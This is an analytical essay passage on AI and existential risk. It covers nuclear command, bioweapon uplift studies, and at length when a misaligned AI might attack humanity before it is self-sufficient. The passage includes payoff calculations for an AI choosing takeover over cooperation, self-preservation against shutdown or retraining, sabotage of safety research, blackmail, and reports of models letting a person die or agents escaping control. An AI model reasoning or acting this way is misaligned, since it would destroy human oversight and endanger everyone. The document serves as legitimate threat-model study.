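These figures do not measure the same thing, since a game of many turns gives a model more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. It also makes little sense to ask how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend nuclear war in general, because its choices may depend on the scenario. Touchent's game offered a risk-free victory, which no real nuclear war would. In Payne's game, each model faced an opponent that was also willing to escalate, and one side was told that its leader was tolerant of risk. A model might also treat a war game as just a game, so its choices there may not show what it would recommend in a real war.

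It is also hard to tell whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Rivera and colleagues noted that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but both comparisons involved older models.

The biggest gap is between a model's answer and an actual launch, because in a real crisis the answer would pass through analysts, officers and a head of government, any of whom might ignore it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether the models' tendencies change what people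 decide.

The experiments do support a narrower worry, that models give inconsistent advice. A model might suggest a nuclear threat the first time a staff officer asks a question and a conventional response the second time, and the officer might not think to ask twice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also describes an experiment with 12 models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. These experiments offer almost no evidence about false alarms or threats to hidden missiles, which seem at least as likely to start a war.

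### Human control of launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 sets a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for both informing and executing those decisions.

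In November 2024, China and the United States jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

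These promises make an autonomous launch less likely, but they do much less to stop a person from acting on a false warning. The Pentagon defines a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorize its targets, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. A president with five minutes to decide and one screen as the only source of information would still be "in the loop".

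Governments have not agreed on what more to require. The Arms Control Association found no shared definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. SIPRI (2026) notes that academics still dispute what "meaningful human control" means, and Russia objects to using the phrase in international agreements. Perry World House does not count the existing statements as formal commitments to renounce autonomous launch.

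The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a more useful minimum. Leaders should know when an assessment comes from an AI, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time may be the hardest to guarantee, because it depends partly on the speed of the other side's missiles. War on the Rocks suggests that states also set a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, which would at least force them to estimate that probability.

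### Whether AI would survive a nuclear war

A nuclear war in the period of dependence would probably end AI too, though not immediately. People could keep some data centres outside the fighting running for years, but replacing the chips would be much harder. Most of the world's advanced chip plants are in Taiwan, which would be close to the centre of any war between China and the United States. AI would dwindle as its hardware wore out unless the survivors rebuilt the chip industry, and survivors who could do that would be far along in rebuilding their civilization.

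Once AI was self-sufficient, whether it survived a war would depend on how much the war destroyed. War would slow the building of replacements, because even an undamaged factory stops when it loses its supplier of bearings. An automated industry would also be an obvious target if it made weapons. The machines might still recover from a single surviving cluster of mines, power plants and factories if it could supply itself with everything it needed. In the early years there might be only one such cluster, and a war could easily destroy it. Fifty years later there might be hundreds, some of them underground or in countries that nobody attacked.

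An AI-triggered nuclear war is one of the better candidates for a catastrophe that leaves no AI successor, at least if the survivors never recover. But nuclear weapons existed on Earth for about eighty years before AI could do much to set them off, so part of the risk is independent of AI. Only the risk that AI adds should count towards an AI filter.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons are expensive, and only nine states have them. Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if an equally destructive technology were cheap. His vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

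That condition roughly describes the world today. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes its three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. Finally, people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

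Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Early nuclear physics did not rule this out. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Humanity was lucky that the bombs were expensive for other reasons, mainly that the material for them was hard to get.

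The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon, and that *n* people are able to. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

If one person in a million would attempt mass destruction given the ability, the chance that at least one of a thousand capable specialists would try is about 0.1 percent. With ten million capable people, the chance is more than 99.99 percent. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and an attempt may fail, but the example shows why a technology that is safe while only experts can use it can become disastrous once everyone can. AI that gave ordinary people expert abilities could therefore make the world vulnerable even if it invented no new weapons.

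Nielsen is not very convinced by the argument that if a planet were so easy to ruin, it would already have happened by accident. Nature tries combinations of matter at random and has tested only a tiny fraction of them, even in billions of years, whereas someone who understands the science can choose which ones to try. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants might learn a good deal of chemistry before discovering that one spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight.

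The hypothesis might still be false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and regards the question as open. That seems right, since nobody has found a cheap and simple way to end civilization and there is no general argument that one must exist.

### Why an obedient AI could still be dangerous

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever used it. "Superintelligence" here means AI that surpasses people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Many people dismiss the risk from AI because they think an AI is unlikely to turn on its makers, and Nielsen argues that they overlook the danger from its users.

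Nielsen starts from the fact that deep knowledge can be used for good and for ill. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine, materials and computers, but also the atomic bomb. An AI that greatly speeds up science would also speed up the discovery of dangerous things and reduce the expertise people need to use them, even if it followed every instruction.

Nielsen doubts that building AI to refuse dangerous requests would be a lasting safeguard, because armed forces will not want a model that withholds information, and neither will many developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing the safeguards on biological information from one such model cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen also complains that much alignment work, which aims to make AI do what people intend, speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities and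 leaves the world just as exposed to them.

Somebody must also want to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders first predicted the end of the world, then tried to bring it about through chemical and biological weapons programmes. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Most groups of this kind have been less competent, and Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence they lack.

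Nielsen takes most seriously the objection that society would defend itself. Governments could control laboratory equipment, have companies screen orders for genetic material, and use the police and intelligence services, with powerful AI to help them. People have usually dealt with new technologies by fixing problems as they arose, and Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term. This approach might fail later if capabilities improved too suddenly for institutions to keep up. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

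The risk therefore depends largely on whether defence keeps pace with attack, which Nielsen's essay does not settle. Nielsen assumes superintelligence from the outset and gives no measurements of how much help AI provides. The argument seems to be a sound reason not to equate an obedient AI with a safe one, but it needs evidence from actual systems to support a forecast.

### How much AI helps with biological weapons

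Early experiments found that language models gave people little help in planning biological attacks. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, compared teams that planned an imaginary attack with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. That same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

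Newer models help much more with written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet. About 5 percent of the language model group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the full set of laboratory tasks. The language model group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the results were consistent with anything from slightly reduced success to more than doubled success.

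So a model that answers questions very well may still not make a beginner competent in the laboratory. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. It also tested only novices, and AI may help people more if they already have the practical skills and lack only some specialist knowledge.

AI companies have taken precautions against chatbots helping people make biological weapons, without waiting for proof that they can. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI began to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions show that the companies could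 no longer rule out the danger through testing, but not that anyone could now make a biological weapon with a chatbot.

### Skills, materials and defences

The example of Aum Shinrikyo can support the sceptics' view as well as Nielsen's. The group had money, laboratories and scientists, but still fell far short of what its leaders wanted. Much of what laboratory workers know comes from practice, like the unwritten knowledge in a chip plant, and an AI's written answers can replace only part of it. Robotic laboratories might one day remove this obstacle, though governments would also have fewer places to monitor.

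Materials can be a bottleneck even when the knowledge is available. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to design, and at least two people produced plausible designs after reading his remarks. As far as anyone knows, nobody built one. Nielsen suggests this may be because it is hard to get the nuclear material, which an AI could not supply by giving advice. Chemical weapons have a different limit. A poison does not reproduce, so an attacker would need enormous quantities to threaten a civilization.

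Defence matters more against a pathogen because it reproduces. AI could help to spot an outbreak early, trace its source and design vaccines and drugs, and far more people would be working on this than on the attack. But a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone, and the infection can spread in the meantime. Designing the vaccine faster helps little if those steps still take months. Measures that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as clean indoor air and good protective masks, avoid much of that delay. If countries had them in place before an attack, even an attacker with an excellent AI might achieve very little.

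To prevent a Great Filter, the defenders would only have to keep enough people alive for civilization to recover, even if many others died.

### What a pandemic would leave running

A pandemic would not damage AI directly, but it could still destroy AI while it depends on human workers, because engineers, miners and truck drivers would fall ill. The decline would be slower than if everyone vanished overnight, since operators would have weeks or months to prepare and the AI could help them plan.

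The survivors could also keep maintaining the machines. If the AI needed only a few thousand people, they might be those who had sheltered on an island or in a sealed building. The AI could help them recover, and the catastrophe would then not have ended their civilization.

A self-sufficient AI might go on mining, building and copying itself after the last person had died. This could happen even if the AI had always been obedient, for example if someone told it to expand the economy and died before telling it to stop. It could then expand visibly outward from its makers' star. An engineered pandemic can therefore act as a filter only while AI depends on people, unless the machines stop for some other reason or a war destroys them too.

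A war could well follow. A government might mistake an outbreak for an enemy attack, or blame one on a rival, while many of its experienced officers were sick or dead. Nielsen similarly argues that terrorists with small nuclear weapons could not end civilization by themselves but might set off a major exchange between states. A minor attack carried out with AI's help could therefore lead to a war that destroys the power stations and factories a pandemic alone would have spared.

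## AI that attacks before it can live without people

A misaligned AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. An AI clever enough to kill everyone would probably foresee this if it was patient, well informed and in no danger. It would then wait until it had the robots and factories to live without people, and the catastrophe would leave a successor. But an AI might attack sooner if it expected people to shut it down first, misjudged its own supplies, or had a goal that did not require it to survive.

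### Why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive

An AI can have a reason to protect itself without fearing death. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It has similar reasons to gather resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal.

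The general idea is now called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Nick Bostrom's more cautious version, that even agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would usually care about it "instrumentally to some degree". An AI that reasoned this way would be reluctant to kill the people who kept it running. Cotra draws that conclusion, writing that AIs would be "taking themselves down with us" if they killed everyone before they were self-sufficient.

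However, an AI's goal of surviving can also give it a reason to attack. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes Omohundro on a chess robot that expects its designer to keep trying to unplug it, and so would acquire the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". If the roboticist also maintains the power supply, attacking would put the robot's power at risk, so its choice depends on whether being unplugged or losing power is the more immediate danger.

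### Would killing everyone be suicide?

The AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic wrote in an online discussion that a misaligned AI could not simply kill all humans, because the electricity would soon fail and the AI would shut off. Jurkovic expected an AI takeover to come only after hundreds of thousands of human-level robots were working in factories, or after an AI had built nanomachines.

The essayist Gwern replied that the AI might last much longer than this. It could store energy in advance, shut down most of the grid in an orderly way and keep a few sites running on solar panels. It would need only one working site to rebuild from. Gwern thought an AI would have this option but did not expect it to be the first choice, just as chemotherapy is no one's ideal treatment for cancer.

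Jurkovic conceded that the power might last for months, and said the argument had been aimed at a crude story in which an AI kills people with no means of maintaining itself. "I don't expect an AI to fumble in this way," Jurkovic wrote. Jurkovic and Gwern still disagreed about how hard survival would be. Jurkovic imagined being uploaded to a computer, with everyone else dead and control of any 10,000 of the world's robots, and thought it would be difficult to last more than a few years and eventually build new chips. Gwern replied that the AI wouldn't need to build chips soon, because the world would still be full of existing ones that might work for decades.

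Another participant guessed that any AI able to kill everyone could probably rebuild, because its software would be improving so quickly that it would need to keep its computers running for only a few more months. Someone else objected that the AI would need enough robots to run the chip plants and all their suppliers, including the makers of ultra-pure water.

If Gwern is right, even a premature attack could leave a successor. In a separate discussion, one writer imagined a brilliant AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots that would scavenge more chips and panels and repair each other. An opponent who had expected the power to fail within weeks agreed that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild, though very slowly. But the example assumes that one chip can run a brilliant AI and that two robots can do all the necessary repairs. Today's strongest models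 run on many chips at once, and the robots would have to reach spare parts before the original parts failed.

### The "young AI" in a hurry

Waiting is dangerous for an AI if its makers might retrain or replace it. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that training could change the AI's goal, which would be catastrophic by the standards of its current goal. Its makers might also abandon it for a better model. Such an AI would have to weigh how fast its goal was likely to drift against how fast its chances of success were improving.

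Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a "young AI" that is slightly more capable than people and already improving itself, but not yet superintelligent. Its owners might switch it off, and other teams might soon build rivals. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI, and that all of them would succeed within two years of each other. If these successes were evenly spaced, they would come about seven days apart, which might not be long enough for the first AI to gain a decisive lead.

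An AI with so little time would have to use crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly simple biological weapon, or releasing a computer virus that took over existing robots. Turchin and Denkenberger think that killing everyone might appeal to it because nobody would be left to switch it off or finish building a competitor. It might also understand human psychology so badly that it killed people to make the world easier to predict. An AI still under its owners' control might stage a nuclear war in the hope that they would release it to help them fight.

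The seven-day gap is the weakest part of this account. If only five teams were serious contenders, the average gap would be nearly five months. Turchin and Denkenberger also say that the natural strategy for an escaped AI is to hide, improve itself and acquire robots before doing anything else. They think an AI with its own nanomachines could probably take over without killing anyone.

Hiding is also risky. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, people would notice a conventional robot industry and attack it before it was finished. In the post's scenario, an AI secretly takes over a country and then spends about a year building robots there, which is when it would be most vulnerable. An AI that expected people to discover its factories might attack before the factories were ready.

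A threat of shutdown still does not explain why an AI would kill everybody. It might copy itself to another computer, bargain with its owners or sabotage the work on its replacement, all without losing its electricity supply. One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait* similarly noted that people with ambitious goals rarely consider taking over the world. Extinction seems more likely as an unintended result, if the AI started a war or an epidemic as a diversion and could not contain it.

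The experimental evidence concerns much smaller acts. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which a model learned from a fictional company's emails that another AI with different goals would replace it. In one extreme version, an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the model often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency. Anthropic's researchers called the scenario highly improbable. The result is some evidence that a model might accept a person's death in a conflict over its goals, but little evidence about whether a model would kill the people it needs.

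### When an early attack would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculated when a self-interested AI would do better by seizing control than by cooperating. The AI earns 1 unit of reward for every step it keeps running. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step, and it discounts future rewards by a factor *γ* per step. Cooperating is then worth

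1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

Attacking costs *C* at once but removes the danger for ever, so it is worth

*γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI, and an attack is worth 99 units minus the AI's losses from the attack. The AI should attack if those losses are below 48.75 units.

Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds and that the AI runs indefinitely afterwards, which an AI that needed people could not expect. If it had only a chance *s* of surviving alone, the 99 would become 99*s*. Even if the AI lost nothing in the attack itself, attacking would then be worthwhile only if *s* were above about 51 percent. Saklakov also notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's odds. Waiting would greatly improve the odds of an AI that was about to become self-sufficient.

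To include waiting, give the AI 100 points if it ends up running indefinitely without people, and nothing if it stops for any reason before that. Suppose an attack now would certainly kill everyone but leave the AI only a 5 percent chance of surviving alone. The attack is worth 5 points. If the AI waits ten years, it will be self-sufficient and an attack will have a 90 percent chance of leaving it running. With a yearly shutdown risk of *p*, waiting is worth

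90 × (1 − *p*)^10.

Waiting is worth 54 points at a risk of 5 percent a year and 9.7 points at 20 percent, both more than the attack is worth. At 30 percent, waiting is worth only 2.5 points, less than the attack. Attacking becomes the AI's better choice once the risk exceeds about 25 percent a year.

The flip point depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to survive alone now, and on how long it would have to wait:

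| Estimated chance of surviving alone now | Yearly shutdown risk above which it attacks, if self-sufficient in 10 years | The same, if self-sufficient in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Slow progress in robotics would make an early attack more tempting, because the AI would face more years of shutdown risk before it could do without people.

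A yearly shutdown risk of 25 percent is plausible for a single model, since AI companies often replace their leading models within a year. But the example leaves out anything the AI gains from operating normally. If each year of running under human control were worth 1 point, the yearly risk above which the AI would attack in the main case would rise from 25 to about 30 percent. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving alone would then attack only if its yearly risk of shutdown were above about 91 percent.

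People could also discourage an attack by offering the AI something better. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future and expect more capable successors to make them obsolete. It proposes paying such an AI to reveal its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety work. The money would go to a foundation that would represent the AI's interests. In the example, if waiting were hopeless, the AI should prefer any reliable offer worth more than 5 points to an attack. If it thought there was only a 50 percent chance that people would keep their promise, the offer would have to be worth more than 10.

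Redwood Research does not expect these early AIs to attack in desperation. The AI in its illustrative story never attempts a takeover. It mostly does what people ask, but quietly sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals.

### Overestimating its robots and supplies

An AI might attack because it wrongly thought it was self-sufficient. It would have to judge how quickly robots wear out and whether it could run a chip plant from written instructions. Nobody has run an industrial economy without people, so it would have no record to learn from. It could rehearse some of the work, but it could not test the whole economy without removing the people. Jurkovic and Gwern could not agree on what 10,000 robots could do, and an AI relying on the same written sources might not know either.

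titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, complains that writers on existential risk concentrate on the best AIs and neglect mediocre and faulty ones. With many AIs in the world, the first to attack might be the one that had most overestimated its chances. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 2 percent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one made it would be 87 percent. In practice, many of them would be copies of one model and would share its errors, so the true figure could be much lower.

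Many of these attacks would fail because the AI was overconfident. An AI that overestimated its robots might also overestimate its virus or its ability to avoid detection. titotal expects faulty AIs to provide "warning shots", failed attacks that alert people to the danger. An attack would end a civilization and leave no successor only if the AI judged its weapon correctly but overestimated its ability to survive afterward.

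Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how likely this combination is. One expected the first AIs capable of a takeover to vary, and thought some would try to break out early whether or not it was rational. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason quite well. The second reader may be right about reasoning in general, but an AI that reasons well can still lack the facts it needs to predict how long an unattended factory will run.

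### Goals that do not require survival

Some goals give an AI no reason to outlive its makers. Omohundro acknowledges that the argument for self-protection fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in charge.

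A more ordinary goal could also be achieved once everyone was dead. Someone in the Jurkovic discussion suggested an AI with a badly written instruction to minimize future global warming caused by people. If it killed everyone, there would be no more human emissions, whether or not the AI kept running. Turchin and Denkenberger retell a similar story by Stanislav Lem, in which people ask a machine to stop population growth. The machine recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate a dangerous pair of genes. The machine is only searching for an effective solution, and harming people is not its goal.

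Someone might also give an AI such a goal on purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that some people will deliberately misalign advanced AIs, as the makers of "ChaosGPT" tried to do shortly after GPT-4 came out. An AI whose only goal was to kill everyone would need to survive until the last person was dead. It might then have reason to keep running, to search for survivors or to prevent another intelligent species from evolving. An AI is therefore most likely to neglect its own survival if its goal has a definite end, such as meeting an emissions target in a particular year.

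An AI that cares little about the distant future would attack only if attacking brought some immediate benefit, as it would for the AI with the emissions target. In Saklakov's model, very short-sighted AIs never attack, because they place too little value on the future that an attack would secure.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether AIs would disempower humanity. It argues that even if power would help an AI achieve a goal, the AI will not necessarily pursue power whatever the consequences, because it may have other goals that it refuses to sacrifice. The same reasoning weakens the claim that an AI would always protect itself, since it might give up survival for another goal. But an AI that cared about many things might care about people too, and then it would have less reason to attack.

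### Threats and captives

An AI that wanted to survive might still make a threat that could destroy it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a young AI could build a doomsday weapon and demand control of the world. If it valued victory highly enough, it could consider blackmail worthwhile even if it expected a 99% chance of having to use the weapon.

A threat of this kind is hard to believe if carrying it out would also destroy the AI. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a way around this, credited to Carl Shulman. The AI could change its own goals so that it valued retaliation even when retaliating would do it great harm, and then show its opponents that it had done so. If they believed it and gave in, it would never have to retaliate, but if they refused, it would now want to retaliate, and both sides could perish.

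The AI could also try to spare the people it needed. Cotra thinks AIs might take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus that infects the brain and enslaves people. They suppose the AI might need only a few of these slaves until it had mastered nanotechnology.

Such a plan could fail because the AI spared too few people, or the wrong ones. A pandemic that killed 99.9 percent of humanity would leave about 8 million survivors. Most of them would know nothing about chip plants or power stations, and many would be too far away to help. Those who did know would have leverage, because the AI needs electricity and people can live without it. A few workers willing to wreck a power station could stop the AI. The survivors might then rebuild their civilization.

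### Which AIs fit

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI attempts a takeover only if doing so is rational by its own standards, and that it judges its chances at least fairly well. An AI that attacks before it can live without people need not meet either condition, which makes it different from the AI people usually have in mind. It still has to be very good at killing people, which is difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at RAND argues that an AI could not easily cause human extinction.

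An AI with very uneven abilities might attack before it could survive without people. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that the first AI capable of a takeover might be far better than people at some things and clearly worse at many others, as language models already are. It might be able to design a very effective pathogen but know very little about maintaining a power station. Companies may sell AIs like this for a time, because a drug company doesn't need its model to understand turbines. The danger would shrink as AIs became better at planning, since they would be more likely to notice which abilities they lacked.

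An AI that gambled sensibly would be a poor candidate for a Great Filter. The AI in the example attacks because it has a 5 percent chance of surviving alone. If a million civilizations ended this way, about 50,000 of their AIs would survive, and many of those might eventually spread into space. For space to remain empty, nearly all of the AIs would have to attack with almost no chance of surviving, either because they had badly misjudged their position or because they did not care what happened to them afterwards.

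## War between rival AI systems

A war between AI systems would probably have a winner, and a winner that could survive without people might spread into space. The war could leave no AI successor only if it damaged every side too badly for any of them to rebuild. AIs able to foresee that outcome would have a strong reason to settle their conflict without war.

Turchin and Denkenberger think people in AI safety have neglected this kind of war. Most expect one AI to improve so quickly that it never has a serious rival, and some expect rival AIs to negotiate so well that they merge. But a rival could appear almost at once. If an AI escaped, its owners would probably still have its code and could run a second copy to hunt the first. If AI improved more slowly, it might merge with governments, and the resulting AI-run states could inherit today's borders and values. These states might fight by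 hacking, by economic attrition or with physical weapons. Physical weapons would be the most dangerous for everyone else.

### Why rational opponents fight

Political scientists have a theory of why rational opponents go to war, and it does not require the opponents to be human. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war always destroys something, both sides would be better off if they agreed in advance to the war's eventual outcome and skipped the fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from making a deal, not just that they were hostile.

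In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. They can instead fight over it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting.

The same reasoning works for two AIs, A and B. Suppose that A would win a war with probability *p*, that the war would destroy a fraction *D* of what they are fighting over, and that the winner would take the rest. War is then worth

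*p*(1 − *D*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *D*) to B.

If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and the war destroys 90 percent of everything, fighting is worth 0.06 of the original total to A and 0.04 to B. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives A between 0.06 and 0.96 of that total. The width of this range always equals *D*, the fraction the war destroys, so a more destructive war widens the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

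Fearon thought rational parties could still fail to reach a deal because of private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give both of them that much. Talking may not help, because anyone can claim to be strong, and a side that proved its strength by explaining its battle plan might spoil the plan.

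The parties might also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. In ordinary business, the prospect of dealing with each other again often discourages cheating, but it doesn't here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

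Finally, the prize might be impossible to divide, like the throne of Spain. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that wars over indivisible prizes are failures of commitment, because drawing lots would settle the matter if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Two AIs could divide computers and power stations quite finely, so they would seldom face this problem unless one of them insisted on being the only AI.

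### Whether AIs could bargain better than people

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied the theory to AI in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how future technology could cause vast suffering. They take seriously the possibility that very capable AIs would avoid destructive wars. Two AIs could each copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report back only what was needed for a bargain, so an AI could prove its strength without exposing a weakness. To make a promise binding, the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, a step called a "value handshake".

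Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar proposal, in which AIs show each other their source code and combine their goals into one. They object that the code could be faked. An AI might show one program and run another elsewhere, so its rival would also have to inspect its hardware and be sure of having found all of it. Even genuine code might not reveal how willing an AI is to fight. Clifton and colleagues suggest that with very complex AIs, the only way to find out might be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

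An AI might be able to start a ruinous war years before it could redesign itself or understand how a rival works internally. At that stage, according to Clifton and colleagues, it might be little better than people at avoiding wars. An AI that knew how to build a more transparent successor might still hesitate to spend time on it if a less scrupulous rival would use that time to get ahead. This seriously weakens the optimistic view, because the early years are also when a war could most easily destroy every AI.

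Better promises would not always help, either, because an AI that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose two AIs each commit to fight unless they get at least 60 percent of the world's resources, each expecting the other to back down. Both commitments are sincere, but the shares add up to at least 120 percent, so the AIs would fight. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could prepare for such clashes by agreeing on a series of fallback bargaining procedures. But an AI that had already committed itself without a fallback would still be bound by its threat.

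Some AIs might also be more willing to fight than the bargaining model assumes. If developers train AIs by rewarding whichever one scores highest, an AI can do well by hurting its opponents, even if this lowers its own score somewhat. Such training might produce something like spite. A spiteful AI would count part of its rival's losses as a gain, so it would accept fewer peaceful splits.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful. It argues, largely from examples in nature, that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. Rivalry does seldom end in extermination, but an AI might be able to wipe out another AI overnight, which no animal can do to a competing species.

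Real systems provide little evidence of how rival AIs would behave. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that escaped control at OpenAI that summer and cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents debated, put pressure on one another, chose leaders and made sacrifices. AI agents can therefore organise themselves, but agents from the same developer may have too much in common to show how real rivals would behave. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models led opposing sides and none ever chose a concession, though these were only games.

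### When it pays to strike first

The analysis so far assumes that the odds of winning do not depend on who starts the war. But attacking first might greatly improve an AI's odds if it could disable its rival's computers before the rival could react. The table shows the average share of the original total that an attacker can expect. Without a war, the two AIs would split everything evenly, so the attacker should compare this share with 0.5.

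| Share destroyed by the war | Attacker has a 60% chance of winning | Attacker has a 90% chance | Attacker is certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If peace would leave two rival AIs with half of the world's resources each, even an AI that is certain to win should prefer peace to a war that would destroy more than half of those resources. An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning should attack if the war would destroy only 20 percent, because it would end up with 72 percent on average. AIs that start wars for gain will therefore mostly start wars that destroy little, and such wars leave the winner with most of the world's industry.

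An AI with little to lose is an exception. An AI that held only 5 percent of the world's resources could double its holdings by winning a war that destroyed 90 percent of the total, although such a weak AI would rarely be confident of winning. The calculation also includes only what the AIs care about. If neither cared about people, both would see little loss in a war that killed everyone but spared the factories.

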